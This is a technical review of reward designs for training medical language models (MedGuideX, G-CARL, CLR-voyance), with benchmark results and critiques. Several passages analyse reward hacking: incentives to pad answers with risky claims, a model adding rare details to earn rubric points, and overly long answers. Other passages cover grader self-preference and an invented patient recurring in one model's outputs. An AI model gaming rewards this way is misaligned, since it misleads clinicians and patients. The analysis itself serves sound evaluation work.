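### MedGuideX's results

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on four benchmarks that weren't part of its training data.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | MedGuideX-9B |
|---|---|---|
| MedCaseReasoning (published case reports) | 32.7% | 41.4% |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 73.2% | 80.1% |
| MIMIC-CDM-FI (abdominal emergencies) | 81.6% | 85.2% |
| ER-Reason (emergency department diagnoses) | 25.7% | 28.7% |
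| **Average** | **53.3%** | **58.8%** |

The headline gain of 10.28% is relative and amounts to about 5.5 percentage points. The largest gains are on MedCaseReasoning and MedQA, which the team also used to choose which training checkpoint to keep. The gains of three to four points on the other two benchmarks are probably closer to what a developer could expect elsewhere. Both models answered with Qwen's thinking mode off, so the training may add less when the original model can reason at length.

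Guideline text was much less useful in its original form. Giving Qwen3.5-9B relevant passages with each question raised its average only to 54.1%, and training it on the raw text lowered the average to 48.5%.

The team also tested a process reward by adding a language-model judge that scored whether the reasoning agreed with a retrieved guideline recommendation. They started from the same imitation-trained model and used the same kind of questions and the same answer reward. The average was 56.2%, 2.6 points lower than without the judge. A better judge might help, but in this experiment checking the reasoning seems to have made the reward worse.

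For the physician evaluation, the team chose 30 MedCaseReasoning cases that both MedGuideX-9B and GPT-5 had diagnosed correctly. Two practising physicians compared the models' explanations without knowing which model wrote them. Each judged 20 cases, including ten that both judged, for a total of 40 comparisons.

| Quality | MedGuideX better | GPT-5 better | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
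| Validity of the reasoning | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| **All judgements** | **93** | **28** | **39** |

The reported win rate of 76.9% excludes ties. The physicians preferred MedGuideX in 58% of all judgements. MedGuideX's lead on completeness may partly reflect length, since GPT-5's explanations are much shorter in the published examples. The study also doesn't show that guideline training improved the explanations, because the physicians never saw any from the original Qwen model.

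### Guidelines as ground truth

Any reward built from a guideline inherits the guideline's faults, and the most predictable fault is that it goes out of date. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* compared American BMJ Best Practice articles from December 2025 and September 2026. Of the 354 topics, 140 (about 40%) had changed in clinically important ways in those nine months. Seven Gemini models followed the new advice 70.9% of the time on average. Giving them the updated article raised this by 15 percentage points, while giving them the old one lowered it for every model.

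One remedy is to keep the guideline outside the model. In *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM*, Schubert, Soyka and colleagues (2025) describe a system that turns a guideline into a checklist each time it reviews a medical record, so an updated guideline takes effect immediately, without retraining. Using GPT-4, the system judged 87% of checklist items correctly on simulated records and 77% on records written by physicians. This approach would keep a grader current, but a model already trained on the old checklist would still need retraining.

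Guidelines also differ between countries. The Gemini models scored 11.1 points higher on American cases than on matching international ones, and giving them an article from the wrong region lowered both scores. Shen and colleagues avoided contradictions by using only American guidelines, so their reward would mark some advice as wrong even though it is correct in other countries.

Conflicts between guidelines are harder to resolve when a patient has several conditions, because every applicable guideline may be current and local. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of a patient in China with heart failure and chronic kidney disease. The heart failure guidelines recommend four types of drug, including a beta-blocker, while the kidney guidelines list three and omit the beta-blocker. A reward based only on the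 kidney guidelines would give no credit for a drug recommended for the patient's heart failure. Guidelines published at different times also set different kidney-function limits for the same drugs. Each MedGuideX function encodes one recommendation, and the pipeline has no rule for choosing between two that conflict.

Finally, a clinician can depart from a guideline for good reasons, such as a patient's preferences or a test that isn't available locally. In the BMJ Best Practice study, nine primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 cases. Only 50.5% of the plans fully met the standard, but only 2% contained a major error, such as an unsafe dose or a missed emergency. Many of the cases fell outside the physicians' usual work, and some plans omitted important tests or treatments. But physicians also write brief notes and spread tests over several visits, so their plans can score lower in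 a strict comparison with the guideline.

The study's four-level scale handles this better than a simple match because it gives full marks to an equivalent drug and separates a harmless omission from a dangerous one. It still can't account for a good reason to depart from the guideline if the case description leaves that reason out. If a patient has refused anticoagulants, the training case has to mention the refusal and the rule needs a branch for it. Otherwise, the reward will train the model to recommend them anyway.

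## G-CARL: facts checked against sources, communication checked by a clinician-edited checklist

A program that encodes a guideline can check a recommendation, but it can't check whether an explanation answers the patient's question or whether the patient will understand it. Both matter when someone photographs a blood test and asks a chatbot what it means. In August 2026, the Chinese technology company Baidu published G-CARL, a training method for models that explain medical reports to patients. It scores the medical facts by looking them up, and uses a clinician-edited checklist to score how well the answer serves the individual patient.

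Baidu built MMedReport, a dataset of real cases, for this purpose and kept 250 cases for testing. Each case contains report images, the patient's question and sometimes an earlier conversation. *MedRepBench* (2025), an older benchmark, covers similar material, including photographs and screenshots of laboratory reports from hundreds of hospitals. Its reward mainly measures how many of the report's findings an answer recovers, regardless of what the patient asked.

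Two of Baidu's examples show why a reply's facts and communication both need checking. In one, a blood test shows normal acidity, high chloride and a haemoglobin of 58 g/L, which is severe anaemia. A model trained to imitate reference answers diagnosed metabolic acidosis and called the anaemia mild, and a model trained with a holistic judge read the chloride as too low. Checking a textbook would expose all of these errors. In the other example, a patient who had given up smoking and alcohol asked whether to continue a medicine. The imitating model ignored the history, and the judge-trained model didn't address the question. A fact check would miss both failures, because every sentence in such a reply could be true.

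### The factual score

A language model splits the answer into claims, such as "a haemoglobin of 58 g/L is severe anaemia". A search program then looks for evidence in about 20,000 drug entries, 18,200 textbook passages and 16,000 guideline passages. A grader built from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B checks whether each claim is supported by the evidence and relevant to the case. Only claims that pass both tests count as valid.

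Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are valid. Coverage is the number of valid claims divided by a target number. If an answer makes 10 claims, 8 of them valid, and the target is 12, precision is 0.80 and coverage is 0.67. The factual reward is their harmonic mean:

$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.67}{0.80 + 0.67} = 0.73$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so an answer that makes a single correct claim has perfect precision but scores only 0.15.

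For *V* valid claims out of *N*, with a target of *K*, the formula simplifies to

$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{2V}{N + K}$$

While an answer is below the target, adding a claim raises the expected reward if the claim's chance of being valid is more than half the current reward. For the answer above, that threshold is 36%. The model can therefore gain by adding a claim that is more likely to be wrong than right, which is a questionable incentive for a medical model. The F0.5 score, a standard variant of the formula that puts more weight on precision, would raise the threshold to 62%.

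Errors were also rare before training, when 93.5% of the claims Qwen3-VL-8B made on Baidu's test cases were correct. At about that rate, going from 10 claims to 12 raises the factual reward from 0.85 to 0.93, while correcting every error in a 10-claim answer raises it only to 0.91. Much of the reward's effect is therefore probably to make the model make more claims.

### Relevance and the target number

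The reward includes coverage and relevance because precision alone is a poor reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that a model can state one correct fact far more easily than 50. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general questions with several combinations of rewards and used GPT-4o to compare the answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
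|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and overall quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, higher weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision but the worst answers, because the model learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

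G-CARL's relevance test should catch that kind of digression. It is less likely to catch statements that concern the report but don't help the patient, such as an explanation of every normal value. Chen and colleagues instead had a model compare the whole answer with the original model's reply. This comparison can penalize padding even when each claim is relevant.

The G-CARL paper also objects to measuring coverage against a target number of claims. VeriScore, the fact-checking method it adapts, uses the dataset's median as the target, which the paper calls "semi-arbitrary". A patient who only wants to know whether to keep taking a tablet may need four facts, and a target of 12 pushes the model to add eight more.

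Clinical notes don't have this problem, because everything that belongs in the note came up in the consultation. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o list the facts in each doctor-patient conversation. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with a single reward, the harmonic mean of the share of those facts that the note contained (recall) and the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported (precision). Precision rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and recall from 0.65 to 0.69, so the notes still left out about three in ten of the listed facts. In a comparison on another dataset, GPT-5 rated the trained model's notes better for completeness and brevity but little different in factuality.

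An explanation of a medical report has to draw on knowledge from outside the report, so nobody can extract a complete list of required facts in the same way. But G-CARL's checklist already lists what the patient needs. It measures coverage better than a claim count does, and the reward might work as well without the target. Baidu's main ablations (experiments that leave out one part of the method) don't test this, because they remove the whole factual score.

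### Claims that no passage settles

When the search finds nothing useful, G-CARL's grader can still accept a claim as "established consensus". Some rule like this is necessary because a collection of 54,000 entries won't contain every ordinary fact, and marking the missing ones as errors would discourage plain explanations. But the grader judges these claims using only what it learned in training, so it can mistake a widespread misconception for consensus.

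One ablation suggests that this matters. The trained model's precision was 96.6% with the full method, 95.4% when the reward had no factual part, and 94.3% when Baidu removed retrieval and left the grader to judge every claim from memory. The one-point gap between the last two may be chance, but the results don't suggest that checking facts from memory is better than not checking them. Knowing the share of claims that pass by consensus would therefore help readers decide how far to trust the factual score.

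Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) at Baichuan, a Chinese company that develops medical models, chose the stricter rule in *Baichuan-M3*, where the reward treats an uncertain claim as badly as a refuted one. Their grader searches medical sources repeatedly and labels each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. They added this check to a rubric because their previous model had learned to meet the common criteria and then add rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which raised the risk of invented details.

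If a model is penalized only for the share of its claims that are false, it can reduce the penalty by padding the answer with trivial truths or by saying very little. Dou and colleagues count claims with the same meaning only once, which limits padding by repetition. They also weight each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer, intending to penalize errors in the main diagnosis more than errors in passing remarks. This weighting may not achieve that, because a trivial remark with a sentence to itself gets a high weight, while a crucial dose in the middle of a long sentence may get a lower one.

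To keep the model from saying too little, they multiply the penalty by a factor that depends on the rubric score *R*:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(R - 0.85)/0.2}}$$

An answer with a rubric score of 0.75 receives less than 1% of its penalty for false claims, one at 0.85 receives half, and one at 0.95 receives 99%. The model can therefore learn to write thorough answers before false claims start to reduce its reward much. The drawback is that a mediocre answer full of errors earns almost the same reward as an equally mediocre one without any.

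The factual reward roughly halved both kinds of unsupported claim at a small cost in rubric score:

| Baichuan-M3 | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With the factual reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

These rates come from a more careful version of the training check, in which GPT-5 extracted the claims and the system ran a live search for each one. During training, the system reused earlier verdicts on claims with similar meanings, which cut searches by about 85%. The team acknowledges that this can treat two claims as equivalent when they differ slightly in dosage. That is a serious error in medicine, and it would be safer to reuse a verdict only if all the numbers match.

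A strict checker can also remove the training signal. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of checking claims while training the same medical model. One of them used the probabilities that another medical model assigned to the possible verdicts, and it labelled more than 97% of claims neutral. Neutral claims earned no reward, so the factual part of the reward hardly differed between answers, even though the checking model had looked accurate on a balanced test set. Ji and colleagues conclude that developers should look at the verdicts a checker gives on the model's own answers during training, because its accuracy elsewhere is a poor guide. G-CARL's consensus rule is unlikely to label most claims neutral, but it could instead pass nearly all of them.

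### The checklist and the total reward

A language model drafts the checklist criteria for each case, and clinicians revise them. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall, much as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. An answer loses points if it makes a mistake listed as a pitfall. Model-written pitfalls didn't help in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, so it makes sense to have clinicians edit them. However, Baidu's ablations don't isolate the effect of the editing or of the pitfalls.

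An illustrative checklist for the blood test might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the anaemia is severe and needs prompt care | 5 | met |
| Explains that chloride is high | 4 | not met |
| Answers the question the patient asked | 3 | met |
| Uses everyday words | 1 | met |
| Pitfall: diagnoses acidosis although the acidity is normal | −2 | triggered |

The positive weights add up to 13. The answer earns 9/13 for the criteria it meets and loses 2/13 for the pitfall, which gives 0.54. A third score covers format, and in this example the answer gets full marks for it. Baidu gives the factual score a weight of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each:

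$$R = 0.4 \times 0.73 + 0.3 \times 0.54 + 0.3 \times 1 = 0.75$$

The format score stops mattering once every answer in the group has the right format. The model then learns from the fact and checklist scores, and it helps to calculate how much each mistake lowers the reward.

| Change to the example answer | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| One more of the 10 claims is invalid | −0.036 |
| The answer triggers a pitfall of weight 2 | −0.046 |
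| The answer misses a criterion of weight 4 | −0.092 |

Leaving out the chloride lowers the reward as much as two and a half false claims. The factual score treats all claims alike, so a wrong dose lowers it no more than a wrong detail about how the laboratory measures chloride. Only the checklist can penalize a dangerous error more heavily, and only if the clinicians anticipated it. The wrong diagnosis of acidosis lowers the reward by about 0.08 in total, because it is both an invalid claim and a pitfall.

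### Results on medical reports

Baidu trained four models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families with GRPO, sampling eight answers per case. GPT-5.2 graded the test answers from −2 to 3 on accuracy, satisfaction of the patient's demands, and expression, following standards that clinicians wrote. The published scores for the three qualities add up to the overall score, so they are probably already weighted. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

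| Training | Overall | Accuracy | Satisfaction | Expression | Claim precision | Checklist recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.626 | 0.980 | 0.388 | 0.258 | 93.5% | 60.7% |
| Imitation of reference answers | 1.718 | 1.040 | 0.403 | 0.275 | 94.2% | 63.4% |
| Holistic judge | 1.766 | 1.089 | 0.407 | 0.270 | 95.9% | 65.5% |
| Checklist and format | 1.720 | 1.046 | 0.406 | 0.268 | 95.4% | 64.1% |
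| Facts and format | 1.748 | 1.074 | 0.404 | 0.270 | 95.8% | 62.8% |
| Facts and checklist | 1.810 | 1.135 | 0.411 | 0.264 | 96.0% | 70.1% |
| G-CARL (all three) | 1.829 | 1.141 | 0.411 | 0.277 | 96.6% | 72.2% |

The method outperformed a holistic judge when the reward included both the checklist and the factual score, but did worse than the judge when either was removed. This is the paper's best evidence for Baidu's central idea, and a reason for developers to be cautious about adopting only one of the two checks. Replacing the case-specific checklists with one fixed rubric lowered the overall score to 1.786, consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' findings on general criteria.

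Accuracy accounts for about 80% of G-CARL's lead over the holistic judge. On expression, G-CARL scored 0.277, barely above the 0.275 of the model trained to imitate reference answers. This suggests that imitating good examples teaches style, such as the use of everyday words, as well as a checklist does and takes far fewer resources.

The rise in checklist recall from 65.5% to 72.2% overstates G-CARL's advantage. G-CARL was trained to satisfy checklist items, which is what recall measures, while the other models were trained on something else. The rise shows that the optimization worked. The claim target may also have raised recall by encouraging longer answers. Claim precision has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

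Baidu also trained the same model with rewards from earlier work. The rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues reached 1.683 and the *MedRepBench* reward 1.722. A reward based on FActScore, an older method that splits text into claims and checks each one, came closest to G-CARL at 1.776. G-CARL's own factual and format scores reached 1.748 without the checklist, so there is not yet evidence that its more elaborate factual formula works better than a simpler one. Direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored 1.032, far below the untrained model. This suggests a problem with the preference data or the training.

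G-CARL beat the holistic judge on all four models, by 0.047 to 0.085 overall. The standard deviations are around 0.01, but they may reflect only variation in answering and grading, not variation between training runs, because Baidu reports similar ones for commercial models it didn't train. On two of the four models, claim precision was less than 0.2 points higher with G-CARL than with the judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much larger general model from early 2026, scored 1.964 without any special training.

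On CMB, a general Chinese medical benchmark, G-CARL raised accuracy on exam questions by 0.63 points. It also raised the score for professionalism in open answers from 3.58 to 3.61, whereas training by imitation lowered the score to 3.48 and training with the holistic judge lowered it to 3.51. These small gains indicate that training on report explanations did not harm performance on other medical tasks.

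### What clinicians and lay readers preferred

Baidu also had people judge the trained model's answers, which few of the projects so far have done. Three clinicians compared anonymous answers to the 250 test cases, and the majority decided each comparison. They preferred G-CARL to both the imitation-trained and the judge-trained model, especially on accuracy and on meeting the patient's demands. The paper's text gives two margins, 136 to 85 and 106 to 64, but doesn't make clear which rival model they refer to. In both, G-CARL won about 62% of the cases that had a winner, a lead too large to attribute to chance.

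This comparison is more convincing than the automatic scores because it used neither the fact-checker nor the checklist grader. Unlike the clinicians' comparison in the ClinRM study, it also includes the models a developer would realistically use instead.

Another 50 people without medical training rated how easy the explanations were to understand and gave G-CARL substantially higher ratings. GPT-5.2's scores for expression had been almost the same for G-CARL and the imitation-trained model. Perhaps the readers found an explanation clearer when it answered the question directly, which the automatic standard counts under satisfaction rather than expression. Their ratings show that the text felt clear, but a patient can still misunderstand an explanation that feels clear. Asking the readers what they would do next, and having a clinician check their answers, would test whether they had understood.

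## CLR-voyance: criteria drawn from what happened to the patient

G-CARL needs clinicians to revise a checklist for every case. Hospital records are another source of criteria because they show what the care team did next. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) used these later events to write rubrics for hospital decisions, then trained and tested models on them. The project comes from ASUS's cloud services arm, working with clinicians in Singapore and Taiwan.

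### Splitting the record

The records come from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified American hospital admissions. The team put the events of each admission in order and cut the sequence at a random point. These events include laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions, transfers and notes. About two-thirds of the cuts fall in the middle third of the events. The model in training is given the events before the cut, up to about 65,000 tokens, and has to advise on what to do next. The team removed diagnosis codes from this part so that the model has to work out the diagnosis itself.

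The team also excluded admissions followed by death or readmission within two years, so that the remaining records would show care that had gone well.

Each case has four questions, one of each kind. The examples here are condensed from the paper.

| Kind | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | How should the team reach a diagnosis for a patient under observation in the emergency department? | Focused assessment, targeted tests, monitoring |
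| Treatment | Which medicines should a patient on the labour ward with low haemoglobin receive? | Oxytocin, iron, fluids, acetaminophen |
| Procedure | Which test does a cardiology patient on nitroglycerin, aspirin and clopidogrel need? | Troponin T (a blood test for heart damage) and an electrocardiogram |
| Uncertainty | How can the team limit the side effects of several strong painkillers? | Check kidney function, watch for slowed breathing, plan the switch to tablets |

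### From later events to a score

Qwen3-32B does all the writing and grading. It first reads both parts of the record and writes a question, a reference answer and the reasoning behind the answer. The question must be answerable from the earlier part alone, and at least one later event must support the answer. For the cardiology patient, that event is a troponin test the next morning.

Qwen3-32B then writes a rubric of about ten criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, on HealthBench's five axes. The criteria draw on the later events but must not mention them. In a separate step, Qwen3-32B grades the trained model's answer, given the reference answer and the supporting events. The reward is the clipped weighted sum described earlier, plus points for the right format.

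The model being trained receives only the score, not the rubric or the reference answer. As with the case-specific rubrics discussed under Health-SCORE, either would reveal the decision, and neither would be available for a new patient.

The published examples suggest that later events sometimes have little influence on the rubric. The rubric for the diagnosis question has 62 points:

| Axis | Criteria | Points |
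|---|---|---|
| Communication quality | 3 | 20 |
| Context awareness | 3 | 19 |
| Completeness | 2 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 7 |
| Instruction following | 1 | 5 |

An answer can earn 20 points for being clear, professionally worded and well organized, but only 7 for accuracy, which it gets by recognizing that the patient needs diagnostic tests. No criterion names anything the team did after the cut, and the supporting event is just the patient's discharge. The question also appears to contain an error. It gives the observation period as about 1.7 hours, but the discharge came nearly 32 hours after admission.

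One criterion in the treatment example has the wrong sign. It deducts 5 points if the answer mentions appropriate doses or ways of giving each medicine. The model's answer did so and scored 65/70, or 0.93, when it should have received full marks. A reward with this mistake trains a model to leave out doses.

### Results

The test set has 7,927 admissions. CLR-voyance-8B, which the team built from Qwen3-8B, scored 84.91%. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 flagship and now several generations old, scored 77.83%, and MedGemma-27B, a larger medical model from Google, scored 66.66%. The table shows percentage scores at each stage of training.

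| Axis | Qwen3-8B (base model) | After reinforcement learning | After merging (CLR-voyance-8B) | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 58.7 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 59.6 |
| Accuracy | 66.6 | 69.2 | 80.8 | 69.7 |
| Context awareness | 77.0 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 82.1 |
| Communication quality | 91.6 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| Instruction following | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| **Overall** | **75.3** | **78.0** | **84.9** | **77.8** |

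CLR-voyance-8B leads GPT-5 by 21 points on completeness and 11 on accuracy, and trails it slightly on communication and instruction following. Its answers average about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to a reward that gives higher scores for listing every clinical step. Long answers can also be a sign of reward hacking, and the comparison does not adjust scores for length with anything like OpenAI's length penalty.

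CLR-voyance-8B's overall score of 84.9 is also hard to interpret. The model scored 66.9 on diagnosis, 72.4 on treatment, 75.0 on procedures and 78.2 on uncertainty. Every question belongs to one of these groups, so an ordinary average can't reach 84.9. The team must have calculated the overall score and the group scores differently, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. CLR-voyance-8B met 73.6% of the positive criteria, compared with 68.2% for GPT-5, so its lead is probably real under this grading scheme but smaller than the overall scores suggest.

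Results on other benchmarks were mostly positive. CLR-voyance-8B scored 41.5 on HealthBench, up from 36.4 for the base model, though OpenAI's estimate of how answer length affects scores implies that about 850 extra characters per answer would produce the same gain. The 8B model also improved by 1 to 5 points on four other medical tests, each with only 200 questions. Nagar and colleagues report that their smaller model, built from MedGemma-4B, fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on DDXPlus, a test of naming diagnoses, even though they say that both of the models they trained improved on every benchmark.

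### Reinforcement learning and merging

Reinforcement learning raised the base model's score from 75.28 to 77.95, about level with GPT-5. Merging the trained model with the base model added another 6.96 points, almost three-quarters of the total gain.

To merge the two models, the team subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from the trained model's to find how much training had changed each one. In each row of weights, they kept only the largest 15% of the changes and added these to the base model. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning can leave noisy changes that damage a model's general abilities, and merging is meant to remove them.

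Surprisingly, discarding most of the changes helped a lot on the task the model had trained for. A second merging method, which discards both the largest and smallest changes, reached almost the same score. But merging didn't raise the overall score of the MedGemma-4B version, which was 63.40 before and 63.35 after. Its accuracy and completeness improved, but its communication score fell by 16 points. The 7-point gain may be particular to Qwen3-8B. Merging depends on the changes from reinforcement learning, so the reward contributed to the second gain too, but the experiments don't show how much.

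Training Qwen3-8B to imitate the reference answers lowered its score from 75.3 to 52.4 and its completeness from 58.7 to 17.8. The reference answers are short and usually name one thing the team did, so an answer that only predicts the next step earns few points, even when the prediction is correct.

The paper has no experiment that isolates the benefit of showing the rubric writer what later happened to the patient. The obvious test would be to have Qwen3-32B write rubrics without that information, train a second model on them, and have physicians compare the two models' answers. Without this test, the gain could come from training on any detailed rubric for hospital cases.

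### One model as author and grader

Qwen3-32B graded the answers in both training and testing, so any systematic errors it makes affect both, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The grader may also favour models from its own family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that many graders score their own answers too generously, even when a program can check each criterion. On HealthBench, this bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 showed the largest effect, and Qwen models showed little.

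*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports the same problem in medical grading. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. A preference for Qwen models could exaggerate CLR-voyance-8B's lead over GPT-5. That preference is less likely to explain the gain over Qwen3-8B, which belongs to the same family.

### What physicians changed in the rubrics

Four board-certified physicians checked the system. Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed cases whose records mentioned the spine or orthopaedics, and two family physicians reviewed cases that mentioned obesity or related terms. Each pair had a senior and a junior member.

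The physicians first edited the rubrics without seeing the model's answer. They completed 230 reviews covering 101 patients and didn't reject any of the questions as clinically invalid.

| Decision on the criteria | Surgeons | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Kept as relevant | 83.1% | 94.0% |
| Reworded | 3.4% | 0% |
| Added, relative to the original number | 2.7% | 0% |

One surgeon made 33 of the 38 wording changes and all 30 additions. Many of the additions required the model to recommend examining the patient first or to take account of recent surgery. The family physicians' lack of edits may mean that they approved of the criteria or put less effort into editing them.

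The physicians were much less satisfied with the criteria for harmful behaviour. Only 71 of the roughly 2,500 criteria were of this kind, and the physicians kept 27 of them. This supports Gunjal and colleagues' suspicion that language models are poor at predicting which mistakes matter. CLR-voyance-8B triggered fewer negative criteria than GPT-5 in the main test (1.30% against 1.79%), but that is weak evidence of safety if physicians would have rejected most of those criteria.

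The physicians then graded CLR-voyance-8B's answers against the edited rubrics. Qwen3-32B agreed with them on 76.7% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.42, compared with 0.70 between physicians. Its agreement was highest on accuracy criteria (0.53) and lowest on communication criteria (0.24). MedGemma-27B, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all had kappas between 0.41 and 0.42, so using one of them as the grader instead would have made little difference overall. Adding five examples of physicians' verdicts to the prompt didn't help either.

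### What physicians found in the answers

The physicians' comments describe errors that don't show up in the headline score. One family physician found the same invented patient, a 45-year-old man having a heart attack, in 14 of about 66 cases, though some of the real patients were women in their seventies. Nagar and colleagues think the base model had memorized this case. Other comments describe unsupported recommendations for emergency heart treatment and new prescriptions that ignored the patient's existing medicines. In about a third of this physician's cases, the answer also contained rambling reasoning that should have stayed hidden.

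The other family physician wrote only one comment, so it is unclear whether a second reader would have found as many inventions. Even so, an invented patient in a fifth of one physician's cases is alarming for a system that drafts hospital notes. The team suggests adding a reward for faithfulness to the record, which seems more urgent than improving completeness further.

### Which answers physicians preferred

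In the blinded comparisons, physicians chose between two unlabelled answers or declared a tie. The table shows how often they preferred CLR-voyance-8B.

| Compared with | Surgeons | Family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, an open medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, the base model | 89.5% | 62.7% |

The two specialties wanted different things. One surgeon valued a long list of possibilities because "missing something is medical negligence", while a family physician wanted the answer first and only the most useful tests, since a hospital can't afford to order everything.

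The two family physicians often disagreed in the comparison with GPT-5. They chose opposite answers in 69 of the 97 comparisons that both judged. If they had chosen at random, they would have disagreed in about half. They probably have different preferences, so the even overall result of 48% describes neither of them well.

Answer length seriously weakens the surgeons' result. When both surgeons chose the same answer, it was the longer one 98.7% of the time. Their median decision times were 13 and 18 seconds per case, although an answer of 8,300 characters takes several minutes to read. They may have read the answers earlier or skimmed them for coverage. Either way, their choices are better evidence that they like thorough-looking answers than that the content was correct. The physicians could also see the reference answer while choosing, which may have favoured the model whose training used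 such references.

The team then asked several language models to choose between the same answers, counting only comparisons on which both physicians had agreed.

| Model choosing the better answer | Agreement with surgeons | Agreement with family physicians |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% |

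MedGemma-27B matched the surgeons best, and Qwen3-32B matched the family physicians best by a narrow margin. GPT-5 matched both groups worst. In the surgeons' cases, it chose its own answer over CLR-voyance-8B's every time, which Nagar and colleagues attribute to self-preference. But GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B also disagreed with the surgeons on about 91% of these comparisons, so self-preference can't be the whole explanation.

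Qwen3-32B's choices are the most revealing because its verdicts were used to train CLR-voyance-8B. It gave CLR-voyance-8B higher scores when grading with a rubric, but usually preferred GPT-5's answer in the surgeons' cases when judging without one. If the surgeons were right, the rubric led Qwen3-32B to credit useful content that it would otherwise have undervalued. If they were mainly responding to length, the rubric may also favor answers for their length.

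### Use in a hospital

CLR-voyance-8B has been drafting notes at an unnamed public hospital for more than six months. An earlier five-month pilot used a different model that had learned from the hospital's own notes. That model picked up the local style but did badly on sections that need reasoning, such as the assessment and the plan. Clinicians choose which sections CLR-voyance-8B drafts, and they accept or edit each draft before saving it. An 8-billion-parameter model is the largest that the hospital's computers can run fast and reliably enough.

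According to Nagar and colleagues, the system drafts thousands of notes a day and has processed more than 1.03 trillion tokens. These figures show heavy use, and clinicians presumably find the drafts convenient. But the team does not report error rates, time savings, effects on patients, or how often clinicians changed a draft. The hospital could easily track changes, since clinicians can already edit the drafts in its system. Review by clinicians is a limited safeguard if they read the drafts as quickly as the surgeons read the answers in the study.

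### Is the care that followed a good standard?

A care team's next action is not always the best one. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RealICU*, had senior physicians review intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, the same database, with full knowledge of what happened later. They rated 2,196 recorded actions:

| Rating | Share of recorded actions |
|---|---|
| Best practice | 72.5% |
| Acceptable | 22.4% |
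| Potentially harmful | 5.2% |

Of the 930 half-hour periods they reviewed, 93 contained at least one potentially harmful action. The rate may differ on ordinary wards, but a reward based on recorded care will sometimes favour a mistake. It can also penalize good advice. *ClinEnv* (2026), another benchmark built on recorded hospital decisions, warns that a clinically reasonable alternative may be marked wrong. A rubric with several criteria reduces both problems, because one questionable action rarely determines the whole score.

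The CLR-voyance rubrics draw mainly on what the clinical team did next. The patient's later health matters mostly through the rule that excludes deaths and readmissions, and a patient may recover despite a poor decision. Nagar and colleagues therefore go too far in describing the rubrics as anchored in "true causal outcomes".

The exclusion rule introduces its own bias by removing many of the oldest and sickest patients, as well as people who received excellent care for a fatal illness or came back for an unrelated injury. The model therefore trains on few end-of-life decisions and few patients who get worse despite treatment. This may help explain one of the physicians' most frequent complaints, that the model paid too little attention to advanced age. The test set has the same exclusions, so the headline score doesn't measure the model's performance on these patients.

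Rewarding completeness could also make advice less safe. In *RealICU*, adding a memory system raised the share of recommended actions that GPT-5.4 included in its top five suggestions from 30.0% to 53.4%, but the share of its suggestions that matched actions flagged as dangerous also rose, from 29.8% to 47.3%. CLR-voyance's rubrics contain few criteria for harm, so they are poorly suited to detecting an increase in dangerous suggestions.

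Hindsight would be more useful if physicians judged the recorded decisions, as they did for *RealICU*, before those decisions became a reward. The training set could then include patients who died or returned to hospital, and decisions that physicians judged harmful could become negative criteria. Reviewing every case would be expensive, but physicians could start with the cases that ended badly, which CLR-voyance excludes.

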